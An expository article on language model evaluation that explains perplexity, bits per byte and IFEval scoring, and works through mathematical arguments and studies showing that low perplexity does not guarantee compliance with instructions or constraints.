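# Language Model Perplexity and Compliance with Specified Constraints

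## What perplexity measures and what compliance measures

A language model is a program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Software can use these probabilities to score existing text or to write new text. Perplexity is the standard score for how well the model predicts existing text, and a lower value means better prediction. Compliance measures whether the text the model writes satisfies stated requirements, such as a word limit, a banned word, a data format or a developer's written rules of behaviour.

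Perplexity and compliance are easy to confuse because a model that predicts text well usually writes well too, and following instructions looks like part of writing well. Developers can also compute perplexity on almost any text with little effort, while compliance takes a separate test, so using perplexity to estimate compliance would be convenient. Whether this works depends a good deal on what each number measures, and researchers use "perplexity" for several different things.

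### From next-token probabilities to perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. A tokenizer, which developers normally fix before training, cuts the text into these tokens. At each position the model outputs a next-token probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a toy model with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

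To score an existing text, one looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and takes the negative logarithm. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Cross-entropy is the average cost over the n tokens of the text:

cross-entropy = −(1/n) × [ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

Here p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁) is the probability of the last token given all the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, which equals the inverse probability of the whole text with the n-th root taken:

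perplexity = exp(cross-entropy) = p(t₁ … tₙ)^(−1/n)

Take the four-token text "Please reply in French", with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the preceding tokens | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Please | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| reply | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| in | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| French | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The negative log probabilities of the four tokens sum to 4.605, so the cross-entropy is 1.151 per token and the perplexity is e^1.151, or about 3.16. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the same answer, since their product is 0.01 and the fourth root of 1/0.01 is about 3.16.

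A perplexity of 3 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely options. Jurafsky and Martin show this with an artificial language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3 on any text in that language. A model that gives "red" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue". Jurafsky and Martin also trained three very simple models on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal and tested them on 1.5 million more. The model that used only the frequencies of single words had a perplexity of 962, the one that conditioned on the previous word had 170, and the one that conditioned on the previous two words had 109.

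### When two perplexities are comparable

Those three figures are comparable because the models shared a test text and a vocabulary. Scores on different texts aren't comparable, since some texts are more predictable than others. The text must also be absent from the training data, or the score will be artificially low. Scores from different tokenizers aren't comparable either. If another tokenizer splits "Please reply in French" into eight pieces, and a second model gives the whole text the same probability of 0.01, the second model's perplexity is the eighth root of 100, or 1.78, against 3.16 for the first model, although both predicted the text equally well.

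Perplexity can make a model look good at a language it has no real knowledge of. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes a model tested on a language whose script never appeared in its training data. The tokenizer breaks the unfamiliar script into very small units, down to single bytes, so the token count rises and the average loss per token falls, which lowers perplexity.

Perplexity also depends on the evaluation procedure, even when the model, text and tokenizer are fixed. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so an evaluator has to split a long text into windows. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports results for the large version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a 1,024-token window, on a standard test set of Wikipedia text. The model's perplexity is 19.44 with separate windows and 16.44 with overlapping windows, which give it more preceding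 text at most positions.

The usual correction for the tokenizer is bits per byte. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and most English characters take one. The number of bytes belongs to the text, so it stays the same whatever the tokenizer does. *Byte Language Models* (2026) states the conversion from cross-entropy:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (cross-entropy ÷ ln 2)

"Please reply in French" has 22 bytes, so the result is (4 ÷ 22) × (1.151 ÷ 0.693), or about 0.30. The eight-piece version also gives about 0.30. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of predictive fit across many kinds of text, prescribes this measure when vocabularies have to differ. Some papers instead report byte-level perplexity, which carries the same information on another scale. *zip2zip* (2025) calculates it by raising ordinary perplexity to the power of one over the number of bytes per token.

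Bits per byte still depends partly on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, measured this with untrained models that gave every token the same probability. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two released tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

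They also compared models that had the same network design and training documents but used 85 different tokenizers. Across these models, bits per byte had almost no correlation with scores on a grammar test (+0.02) and only a weak one with scores on a school mathematics test (−0.30). We should therefore treat bits per byte as a fair measure of how compactly a tokenizer and a model together encode a text. A gap in bits per byte between two models may come from the tokenizer alone, so the cleanest comparisons use the same tokenizer for both.

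### Four quantities that share the name

Researchers apply the perplexity formula to different texts and with different scoring models, and studies often use the bare word for all of them.

| Kind | Text | Scoring model | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus perplexity | Held-out text by other writers | The model under study | Rating the model |
| Reference perplexity | A given reference response, after its prompt | The model under study | Rating its fit to a desired answer |
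| Self-perplexity | The response that the model has just generated | The same model | Estimating its uncertainty |
| Judge perplexity | A generated response | A second model | Rating fluency |

Corpus perplexity is the classic measure. *Byte Language Models* computes the per-byte equivalent on 18,523 held-out documents, including web pages, books, Reddit posts, code and Wikipedia articles.

*Perplexity*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect evaluation software, gives a simple example of reference perplexity in which the software scores only the last token of "The capital of France is Paris", given the tokens before it. However, a good score on a reference answer is not the same as a correct answer. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the surprisal of the right answer to a multiple-choice question (its negative log probability, in bits) into three parts: the surprisal of producing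 any of the listed options, of picking the right one, and of spelling it out. Accuracy depends only on the second part. For one of their untrained models, the right answers to a well-known set of exam questions had an average surprisal of about 135 bits, of which about 95 came from producing any listed option.

Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, had four models respond to prompts with instructions and computed each model's perplexity on its own response, or self-perplexity. The idea is that a high value might flag a response that breaks an instruction. A low value can also result from how the software chooses tokens. If it always picks the most probable one, self-perplexity will tend to be low, and as Jurafsky and Martin point out, text produced this way is generic and often repetitive.

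The closest example of judge perplexity here is *Ask a Local* (2025), which scores the words of an answer under several specialized models to find false statements. Most users of judge perplexity want to rate fluency instead. Because raw perplexities differ in scale between models, *Ask a Local* first rescales each model's values by its scores on the words of the question. Judge perplexity also works on text that no model wrote. *Institutional Books* (2026) scored text from scanned books with a model of 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), after finding that its perplexities predicted those of a 14-billion-parameter model well.

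A claim about one of these quantities does not necessarily hold for the others. A model's perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text can fall while its self-perplexity rises, and a second model can assign low perplexity to a fluent response that ignores every instruction in the prompt.

### Predicting given text and generating new text

When computing corpus perplexity, the evaluator supplies the true preceding text at every position, which matters a great deal for compliance. If the model gives most of its probability to a wrong word, it is penalized at that position, but the evaluator then adds the correct word to the context and scores the next position. Jurafsky and Martin describe the same procedure in training, where it is called teacher forcing.

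During generation, by contrast, the software picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. Nobody corrects the text along the way. If a reply to "Please reply in French" opens with an English word, every later probability is conditional on that word. The evaluator then checks the finished reply for compliance.

Compliance also depends on the method for picking tokens, which corpus perplexity doesn't measure. One common setting is the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. Suppose the prompt in the toy model above forbids the word "your". At a temperature of 1, the model produces the word at this step 15% of the time. By Jurafsky and Martin's figures, that rate falls to 7% at a temperature of 0.5 and to roughly zero at 0.1. The model's perplexity on any given text is the same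 in all three cases, because evaluators compute it from the unadjusted probabilities. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (Meister and Cotterell, 2021) reports a related effect: how closely the statistics of generated text matched those of human writing, for example in the variety of vocabulary, depended heavily on the generation method as well as on the model's architecture.

Perplexity became the usual proxy for quality largely because it is inexpensive to measure. Jurafsky and Martin hold that the best way to evaluate a model is to put it into an application and measure how much the application improves, but that this is often very expensive. Perplexity needs no labels, because the next token in the text is the right answer. Developers also get it from training, which lowers the model's cross-entropy, and perplexity is a direct function of cross-entropy.

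Perplexity also changes smoothly with the probabilities a model assigns. If training raises the probability of "Please" in the earlier example from 0.10 to 0.12, perplexity falls from 3.16 to 3.02, even if another token is still the most probable and the generated text stays the same. The result of a pass-or-fail test on one response changes only if the text does. Jurafsky and Martin write that improvements in perplexity usually correlate with improvements on tasks but don't guarantee them, and they advise confirming any gain on a real task.

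Perplexity is most closely linked to the training objective in a base model, which is trained only to predict text. A base model continues a prompt with text that its training data makes likely, so it may continue an instruction with another instruction. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on example responses, human preferences or both, so that it follows requests. (Jurafsky and Martin use "instruction tuning" only for training on example responses and call training on preferences "alignment". This report uses the term for both because many released models have had both.) Training on example responses still minimizes cross-entropy, but on a collection of instructions and answers. Training on preferences instead makes responses that people accepted more likely than ones they rejected. After that stage, there is little reason to expect the model's perplexity on ordinary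 web text to have improved.

### Constraints, specifications and violations

A constraint is a stated requirement that an output either satisfies or violates. The specification is the full set of constraints that apply to an output, or to a model's behaviour in general. The violation rate is the share of outputs that break at least one applicable constraint, and the compliance rate is one minus the violation rate. These definitions don't involve probability. A low-perplexity response of 101 words violates a 100-word limit, and it counts as much towards the violation rate as a page of gibberish in the wrong language.

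Some constraints are easy for a program to check. It can count words, search for a banned term or test whether the output is valid JSON, a common data format. Others need a judge, meaning a person or another model that reads the output and gives a verdict. This verdict is different from judge perplexity, which is a probability score. Real specifications mix both kinds of constraint. Jurafsky and Martin quote from the 1,700-word standing instructions that Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4. These include a minimum length for bullet points, which a program could check fairly well, and a requirement to use a natural and warm tone in emotional conversations, which no simple program could check.

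*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) explains that human judges are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, while a model judge is cheaper but its mistakes directly affect the results. Researchers often combine methods. For example, *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) checks responses with code where possible and uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge for a benchmark that includes constraints on style and situation. A violation rate estimated by a model judge reflects the judge's own errors, so it deserves somewhat less trust than a word count.

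### IFEval and its scoring

IFEval, a benchmark built by Zhou and colleagues, uses only constraints that a program can check. Each of its 541 prompts combines a task with one or more instructions, which come from 25 types. These include required and forbidden words, the language of the response, the number of words, sentences or paragraphs, JSON format, all capitals or all lower case, an exact closing phrase, and a ban on commas.

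The researchers made the prompts by attaching one to three randomly chosen instructions to a basic task. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to vary the phrasing. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand. Without varied phrasing, a model might do well just by handling one familiar wording.

Even these checks can reject a response that follows the instruction. If a model is asked to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", it may write the sentence in bold, and the formatting marks then prevent an exact match. IFEval therefore supplements strict scoring, which checks the response as written, with loose scoring, which checks eight versions of it and counts the instruction as followed if any version passes. The versions are the original and the results of applying three edits, singly and in every combination: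 removing bold and italic marks, removing the first line, and removing the last line. Removing the first line helps when a model writes a polite preamble before correctly formatted JSON, which is the example *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) uses.

Loose scoring introduces its own errors. A response over the word limit can pass once its first line is removed, so Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. Strict scoring is more relevant when another program has to read the output, because a polite preamble makes the JSON unreadable.

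There are also two ways to count compliance. The instruction-level score is the share of individual instructions that the model followed. The prompt-level score, which is what "compliance rate" means here, is the share of prompts for which it followed every instruction. The two scores can differ widely. If every prompt has three constraints and a model satisfies each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, the instruction-level score is 90%, but the prompt-level score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and the violation rate is 27%. With ten such constraints, the prompt-level score would be only 35%.

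The assumption that failures are independent is often doubtful. The prompt-level score would be 90% if the three failures always occurred in the same responses, and 70% if no response had more than one. The instruction-level score alone is therefore not enough to determine the prompt-level score.

The first published results show how much the choice of score matters. They are far too old to say anything about current models, but the arithmetic has not aged:

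| Model (2023) | Prompt, strict | Instruction, strict | Prompt, loose | Instruction, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 43.1% | 55.8% | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Later papers report different figures as the IFEval score. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* gives the prompt-level strict figure in its main results, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) gives the average of all four. With the figures above, averaging would raise GPT-4's score from 76.9% to 81.3% and PaLM 2 Small's from 43.1% to 51.2% for the same responses. Differences of this size could easily affect a correlation between perplexity and IFEval scores taken from several papers.

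IFEval also does not measure response quality, by design. Heo and colleagues give the example of a request for a short summary of the solar system that names no planets. "Objects in space around a star" complies but is vague and nearly useless, while an informative sentence that mentions Earth and Mars does not comply. A judge rating general quality would probably prefer the informative sentence, even though it breaks the rule.

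The same gap appears in training. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* tested methods for selecting a smaller, better set of training examples. These methods improved scores on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the model trained on the full dataset still did better on IFEval.

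## What the mathematics allows one to infer

A model's perplexity and its violation rate both depend on the probabilities it assigns to text, so a low enough perplexity limits the violation rate. At ordinary response lengths, this limit is too loose to be useful. A tendency to break a rule lowers the probability the model assigns to a compliant response by a single factor, and perplexity averages that reduction over every token.

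### What a violation costs

Take a prompt that states a constraint C, such as a ban on a word, and let p(C) be the probability that a response sampled from the model satisfies it. The violation rate on this prompt is 1 − p(C). Now build a second model that never violates the constraint and is otherwise the same. It gives every violating response a probability of zero and scales up the compliant ones in proportion, so that they again sum to one. Statisticians call this conditioning the model on C. The probability of a compliant response x rises from p(x) to p(x) ÷ p(C). Perplexity is that probability raised to the power −1/T, where T is the number of tokens, so

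perplexity after conditioning = perplexity before × p(C)^(1/T)

Suppose a model complies with a constraint only 1% of the time, and a compliant response has 500 tokens. Restricting the model to compliant responses multiplies its perplexity on that response by 0.01^(1/500), or about 0.991. If the restricted model, which never violates the constraint, has a perplexity of 10.00, the original model has a perplexity of 10.09, which is about 0.9% higher.

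The same calculation is simpler in natural logarithms, which measure loss in nats. A compliance probability of 1% adds −ln 0.01 = 4.61 nats to the total loss, regardless of the response's length. Over 500 tokens, that is 0.009 nats per token. The table gives the increase in perplexity, relative to the conditioned model, for other lengths and compliance rates.

| Response length | Complies 1% of the time | Complies 50% | Complies 99% |
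|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 26% | 3.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 tokens | 4.7% | 0.70% | 0.01% |
| 500 tokens | 0.93% | 0.14% | 0.002% |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.23% | 0.03% | 0.0005% |

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) give a version of this argument for images in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, crediting earlier work by van den Oord and Dambre. They mix a good image model with white noise so that 99% of samples are noise. The mixture's log-likelihood is at most 4.61 nats per image below the good model's, whereas the gap between two ordinary models can be thousands of nats, even for images of 32 by 32 pixels. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) repeats the argument and responds by measuring the error rate sample by sample, which is also how a compliance rate is measured.

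*Constraint-Aware Training* (2026) splits the excess loss at each position into the loss from misjudging the allowed tokens relative to one another and −ln of the total probability on the allowed tokens. In the toy model from the previous section, which gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "your" 0.15, a ban on "your" leaves 0.85 for the allowed words. The loss on "all" is 0.821 nats, of which 0.659 comes from choosing among the allowed words and 0.163 from the probability still on "your". In a 500-token response where the banned word has a meaningful probability only at this point, a 15% violation rate adds 0.0003 nats per token.

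All of this assumes the most favourable measurement, which is reference perplexity on a compliant response to a prompt that states the constraint. Corpus perplexity on Wikipedia articles involves no such prompt, so p(C) is not part of the calculation.

A prompt can sometimes reduce the weight of a bad component, however. Theis and colleagues point out that their mixture may still classify images or fill in missing pixels well, because the visible part of the image shifts the weights. With text, if the good component predicts a 100-token prompt better by 0.1 nats per token, or 10 nats in total, its weight in the response rises from 1% to 99.6%. But a component that obeys a word ban and one that ignores it may differ only in how they respond. They would then predict the prompt equally well, and the weights would stay at 1% and 99%.

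### A better predictor that violates more

Real models differ in more than compliance, and small differences in wording can easily outweigh it. Let model A violate a constraint 1% of the time and model B 50% of the time. Suppose B is slightly better at everything else, by 0.02 nats per token. On a 500-token compliant response:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 1% | 50% |
| Cost of violations | 0.01 nats | 0.69 nats |
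| Advantage in wording | none | 10 nats |
| Net loss relative to A's wording | 0.01 nats | −9.31 nats |

B's perplexity is about 1.8% lower than A's, although B violates the constraint fifty times as often. B's perplexity would remain lower until B violated the constraint 99.995% of the time.

An advantage of 0.02 nats per token is small by the standards of published results. In Hugging Face's GPT-2 example, the switch from separate to overlapping windows alone lowered the measured loss by 0.17 nats per token, about eight times B's assumed advantage.

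The example proves only that the ranking can reverse. Better predictors may still comply more in practice, because the same training or additional parameters could improve both prediction and compliance. Whether they do is an empirical question. Researchers have measured reversals in fine-tuning and compression experiments.

High compliance does not imply low perplexity. Theis and colleagues describe an image model that stores its training images and returns them with imperceptible noise. Its samples look perfect, but it assigns very low likelihood to new images. The textual equivalent is a program that answers every prompt with "I don't know", which satisfies almost any word limit or word ban.

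### The guarantee that does hold

Perplexity does guarantee something about compliance if the text it scores never violates the constraint. The guarantee uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the model's cross-entropy minus the cross-entropy that the true probabilities would achieve, measured here per response rather than per token.

The proof rests on the data-processing inequality. If one reduces two distributions over texts to their probabilities of a single yes-or-no outcome, the divergence between them cannot increase. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies this to correct and incorrect solutions of mathematics problems. When the target distribution succeeds with probability η and the model with probability α,

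KL ≥ η ln(η ÷ α) + (1 − η) ln((1 − η) ÷ (1 − α))

For a constraint that the true text always satisfies, η is 1 and α is p(C). The second term vanishes, which leaves KL ≥ −ln p(C). Rearranging gives

violation rate ≤ 1 − exp(−KL)

The bound also holds for averages over many prompts, because the exponential function is convex.

A realistic excess loss of 0.01 nats per token puts perplexity 1% above the best possible. Over 500 tokens the excess totals 5 nats, and the bound allows a violation rate of up to 99.3%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would require a total excess of no more than 0.01 nats, or about 0.00002 nats per token, which means perplexity within 0.002% of the optimum. The bound is more informative for short outputs. At the same 0.01 nats per token, a 20-token response violates the constraint at most 18% of the time, and a one-token response at most 1%.

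The bound is loose because it attributes all of the excess loss to violations. In most models, much of that loss presumably comes from wording, and the true violation rate is far below the bound, but perplexity alone is not enough to determine how far. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gives a related bound, about how similar two responses from one model tend to be, that has the same weakness. That bound grows with the square root of the response length and is informative only when the divergence of the whole response is below one nat.

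In practice, one generally cannot estimate the KL divergence because the true distribution of text is unknown, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Coverage Principle*. An evaluator can measure cross-entropy, but this includes the natural unpredictability of the text as well as the model's errors. A cross-entropy of 1.15 nats per token over 500 tokens gives only an upper limit of 575 nats on the divergence, which is too high to guarantee anything. If a model learns from another model whose probabilities are available, however, one can calculate its divergence from that teacher.

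The assumption that the true text never violates the constraint matters just as much. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) proves that if the reference text contains invalid outputs, a model with a finite divergence from it must produce some too. If 10% of the reference responses break a rule and the model's divergence is 0.05 nats per response, the inequality above implies that the model must break the rule at least 3.1% of the time. With a perfect fit the rate would be exactly 10%, so a base model that predicts people's answers perfectly will exceed word limits as often as people do.

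### The same model under different decoding

The bound applies to responses sampled at a temperature of 1, where the software draws tokens from the model's unadjusted probabilities. As the earlier temperature example showed, other settings change the violation rate but not corpus perplexity. The change in the violation rate can be very large over a long response.

Suppose a response has 500 tokens and complies only if all of them are right. At each position, the model gives the right token a probability of 99.9% and a single wrong token the remaining 0.1%. At a temperature of 1, about 39% of responses contain at least one error. A temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, so the chance of a wrong token at each position falls to about one in a million, and only about 0.05% of responses contain an error.

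Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, can make compliance change abruptly. Suppose compliance depends on a single token, and the model gives a compliant token a probability of 0.51 and a violating token 0.49. Greedy decoding then always complies, but if further training swaps the two probabilities, it always violates the constraint. The swap raises the loss on the compliant token by only 0.04 nats, or 0.00008 nats per token over a 500-token response, so no perplexity threshold could reliably separate the two models.

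### The copying theorem

The examples so far use invented models. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a broad class of real models. The task is to copy a string of zeros and ones exactly. This is a constraint in the strict sense, since one wrong bit makes the copy fail.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for language models, in which each position can use only the tokens up to that point.
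- Its position embeddings, the numbers that encode where each token stands, stay within a fixed bounded range however long the input is. Veličković and colleagues say that this is true of most methods in common use.
- The software uses greedy decoding.
- There is some infinite string whose opening stretches the model copies correctly at every length, with a probability of at least 1 − γ on each bit, where γ is below one half.

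Under these assumptions, for every sufficiently large length there is another string that the model fails to copy, even though the model's log-perplexity on that string is at most slightly above −ln(1 − γ). If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, γ is zero. The log-perplexity on the failed strings then approaches zero as they get longer, so the perplexity approaches 1, the best possible value.

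The proof depends on a continuity theorem by Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. For any tolerance, one can change some share of the input tokens, other than the last, without moving the model's next-token probabilities by more than that tolerance. The share depends on the model but not on the length of the input. In a long enough string, a single flipped bit is below that share, so the probabilities barely move and the model outputs the original string instead of the altered one. This is one mistake, and its loss is divided by the length of the string. If the model gives the flipped bit a probability of one in a million, the loss on that bit is 13.8 nats. Over 10,000 bits, with certainty on all the others, log-perplexity is 0.0014 and perplexity is 1.0014.

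The perplexity in the theorem is a slight variant of reference perplexity. It scores the correct bits, but each is conditional on the bits the model has already output rather than the correct ones.

Veličković and colleagues checked the prediction on a small Transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits, and on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with about four billion parameters. They compared a string of zeros with one that ended in a single 1. As the strings grew longer, the predicted probabilities and log-perplexities for the two converged, and the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The researchers drew trend lines through the Gemma results, which were noisy partly because the model sometimes assigned probability to a line break or an end-of-turn marker too early.

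Pasten and colleagues provide separate evidence for continuity. They gave several models a sequence of 190 zeros and asked for the next digit, then repeated this with 100 altered versions. When they altered a single digit, no model changed its answer in any version. Models were most sensitive to changes near the end of the sequence. The Gemma test changed one bit there, so it was a fairly demanding test of continuity.

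The theorem proves that failures exist, but not how common they are or how long a string must be before they appear. The Gemma test covers one pair of strings and one small model. Under random sampling, the conclusion also depends on the chance of a stray error staying small over the whole string, which the proof does not establish for every model.

Even so, continuity limits how reliably a model of this class can follow instructions in very long prompts. Two prompts might differ in only one word, with one asking for a reply in French and the other in Dutch. Beyond some prompt length, the model must give nearly the same probabilities for the first token of both replies, so it cannot reliably start both in the right language. That length may be far greater than any prompt in actual use.

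### Confidence and accuracy on a single answer

Length is not the only source of trouble. Veličković and colleagues also consider a model that makes one two-way choice per prompt, always with the same confidence 1 − γ, and is right in a share a of cases. Its average loss is

log-perplexity = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

Compare a model that is right 90% of the time with 99% confidence and a model that is right 85% of the time with 85% confidence:

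| | Loss from right answers | Loss from wrong answers | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, 99% confident | 0.9 × 0.010 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 4.605 = 0.461 | 0.470 |
| 85% accurate, 85% confident | 0.85 × 0.163 = 0.138 | 0.15 × 1.897 = 0.285 | 0.423 |

The more accurate model has the worse perplexity. If the right choice is the compliant one, the more accurate model has a violation rate of 10% under greedy decoding, and the other model has a rate of 15%. With sampling at a temperature of 1, the rates are 10.8% and 25.5%. Choosing the model with the better perplexity therefore leads to more violations under both methods, and the difference is larger under sampling.

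Overconfidence causes this reversal. With 90% confidence, the 90% accurate model would have a log-perplexity of 0.325, well below the other model's. At 99% confidence, it needs an accuracy of 91.0% to match the other model. Underconfidence can mislead in the opposite direction. A model that is 90% accurate but only 60% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.551. If further training raises its confidence to 80%, its perplexity will improve even if its accuracy falls to 77%.

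To see whether this happens in training, Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to decide whether each contained an odd or even number of ones. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of familiar lengths, more accurate checkpoints tended to have lower log-perplexity, with a correlation of −0.94. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so more accurate checkpoints tended to have worse perplexity, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst scores. This was one small model on an artificial task, but the results suggest that perplexity is a better guide to accuracy on prompts like those in training than on unfamiliar ones.

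### Is averaging to blame?

One could object that the information is still present and that the problem is the averaging. The total loss on a 500-token response still includes the 4.61 nats from poor compliance, and anyone can recover that total by multiplying log-perplexity by the number of tokens.

This is correct for two models that differ only in compliance, where a gap of 4.61 nats per response would be easy to see in the totals. But the comparison of models A and B above already used total losses, and B's was 9.3 nats lower. Multiplying both scores by 500 doesn't change the ranking, because the total also combines wording and compliance into one number.

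Fang and colleagues blame averaging for the failures of perplexity on long texts and propose scoring only the key tokens. Veličković and colleagues discuss this objection. The copying theorem supports it, since the mistake disappears from the score only after dividing by the length. But the confidence formula involves a single output, so there is nothing to average within a response, which is evidence against the objection.

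Chen and colleagues raise another problem with the total KL divergence. It is the mean, over true responses, of the log of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability, so a few extreme cases can make it large. They therefore study what they call coverage, measured by how often the ratio is N or more. This determines how well a system does if it draws about N responses and keeps the best. On a graph reasoning task, KL divergence improved steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse. KL divergence also grew in proportion to sequence length, but coverage did not.

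Their work helps explain the figure of 4.61 nats, which is the natural logarithm of 100, the average number of draws needed to get one compliant response when the compliance rate is 1%. A user who can check responses and discard the bad ones may be content with such a model, though this takes more computing time, but a user who takes the first response will find it useless. Judging the model by perplexity gives a result much closer to the first user's view than to the second's.

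*Constraint-Aware Training* shows how to split the loss so that the compliance part can be computed separately, if one knows which tokens the constraint allows. For most constraints, generating responses and counting the violations is simpler. A hundred responses are more than enough to distinguish a 1% violation rate from a 50% rate.

### Why good predictors still make errors

Perplexity barely registers violations, and good prediction may itself produce errors. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue that it does so in the case of false statements. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of those days.

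Some facts follow no pattern, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Many such facts may be missing from the training data, but they make up a predictable share of new text. The share of training facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of it. A calibrated model must assign about that much probability to unseen statements. Because it can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. If half of the lunch facts in the training data appear exactly once, about half of the model's statements about lunches will be false. This result assumes that the training data has no errors, that possible falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that the unseen facts can't be inferred from the seen ones.

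Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to any set of outputs that one chooses to call errors. They turn the model into a classifier, which labels an output valid if its probability is above a threshold, and test it on an equal mix of valid outputs and random errors. For a model without prompts, the bound is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid outputs ÷ number of errors) − miscalibration

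Training on cross-entropy tends to produce calibration because the miscalibration term equals the slope of the loss with respect to raising or lowering the probability of all outputs above the threshold together. If such an adjustment would reduce the loss, further training can easily make it, so the term should be close to zero once training has settled.

The theorem holds for any set of errors, so one can define errors as responses that violate a constraint, but for most constraints the resulting bound is weak. A ban on commas, for example, is a simple pattern, so a capable model can separate valid responses from violations with a misclassification rate near zero. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about spelling, where models rarely err. Many constraints also leave an enormous number of valid responses. In the version of the theorem with prompts, the bound subtracts the largest number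 of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt, so one open-ended prompt with a mild constraint can make the bound negative.

The argument is even weaker for constraints that a system can check. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors that a system can detect by comparing the output with a source text, because it can filter them out. The same reasoning applies to wrong word counts, banned words and invalid JSON. The argument applies best to constraints that depend on arbitrary facts, such as a requirement to cite only real court cases or to give correct dates of birth.

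Kalai and colleagues also describe causes of error that apply better to ordinary constraints, such as a model's inability to represent the rule. A model that uses only the previous two words cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of", so it must be wrong at least half the time when both are equally common. For the same reason, it could not follow an instruction given at the start of a long prompt. Letter counting is a more recent example. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts, probably in part because it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and correctly counted one.

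Predicting ordinary text well can also directly make a constraint harder to follow. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured how likely a model was to produce a word when it was not banned, then told the model not to use it. Across 40,000 samples, the fitted violation rate rose from about 5% for words with a baseline probability near zero to about 45% for words that were nearly certain. The baseline probability explained the average rate well but left much of the variation between prompts unexplained. Low perplexity on ordinary text is not evidence that a model can obey a ban on the obvious next word, because obeying it requires the model to depart from what it would otherwise predict.

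The mathematics does not make errors inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues limit their conclusion to base models, and observe that a program with a fixed list of answers that otherwise replies "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Such a program would also be badly calibrated and predict text poorly. Training after the base stage can likewise reduce errors while sacrificing some predictive fit.

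## Comparisons across models of different size and training

Mathematically, a better predictor can violate more constraints, but how often this happens in real models has to be measured. The obvious test is to check whether perplexity and compliance improve together across many models. Most comparisons across models measure only one of the two, relating either perplexity to accuracy on question-answering tests or model size to how well models follow instructions.

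### Models with equal loss

The best evidence for perplexity comes from question answering. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) review what they call the perplexity–capability correspondence. Base models, which are the product of pretraining, tend to do equally well on other tasks if they learn from the same data and reach the same loss on held-out text, even if they differ in size, length of training or internal design. The loss is cross-entropy, so the finding concerns corpus perplexity.

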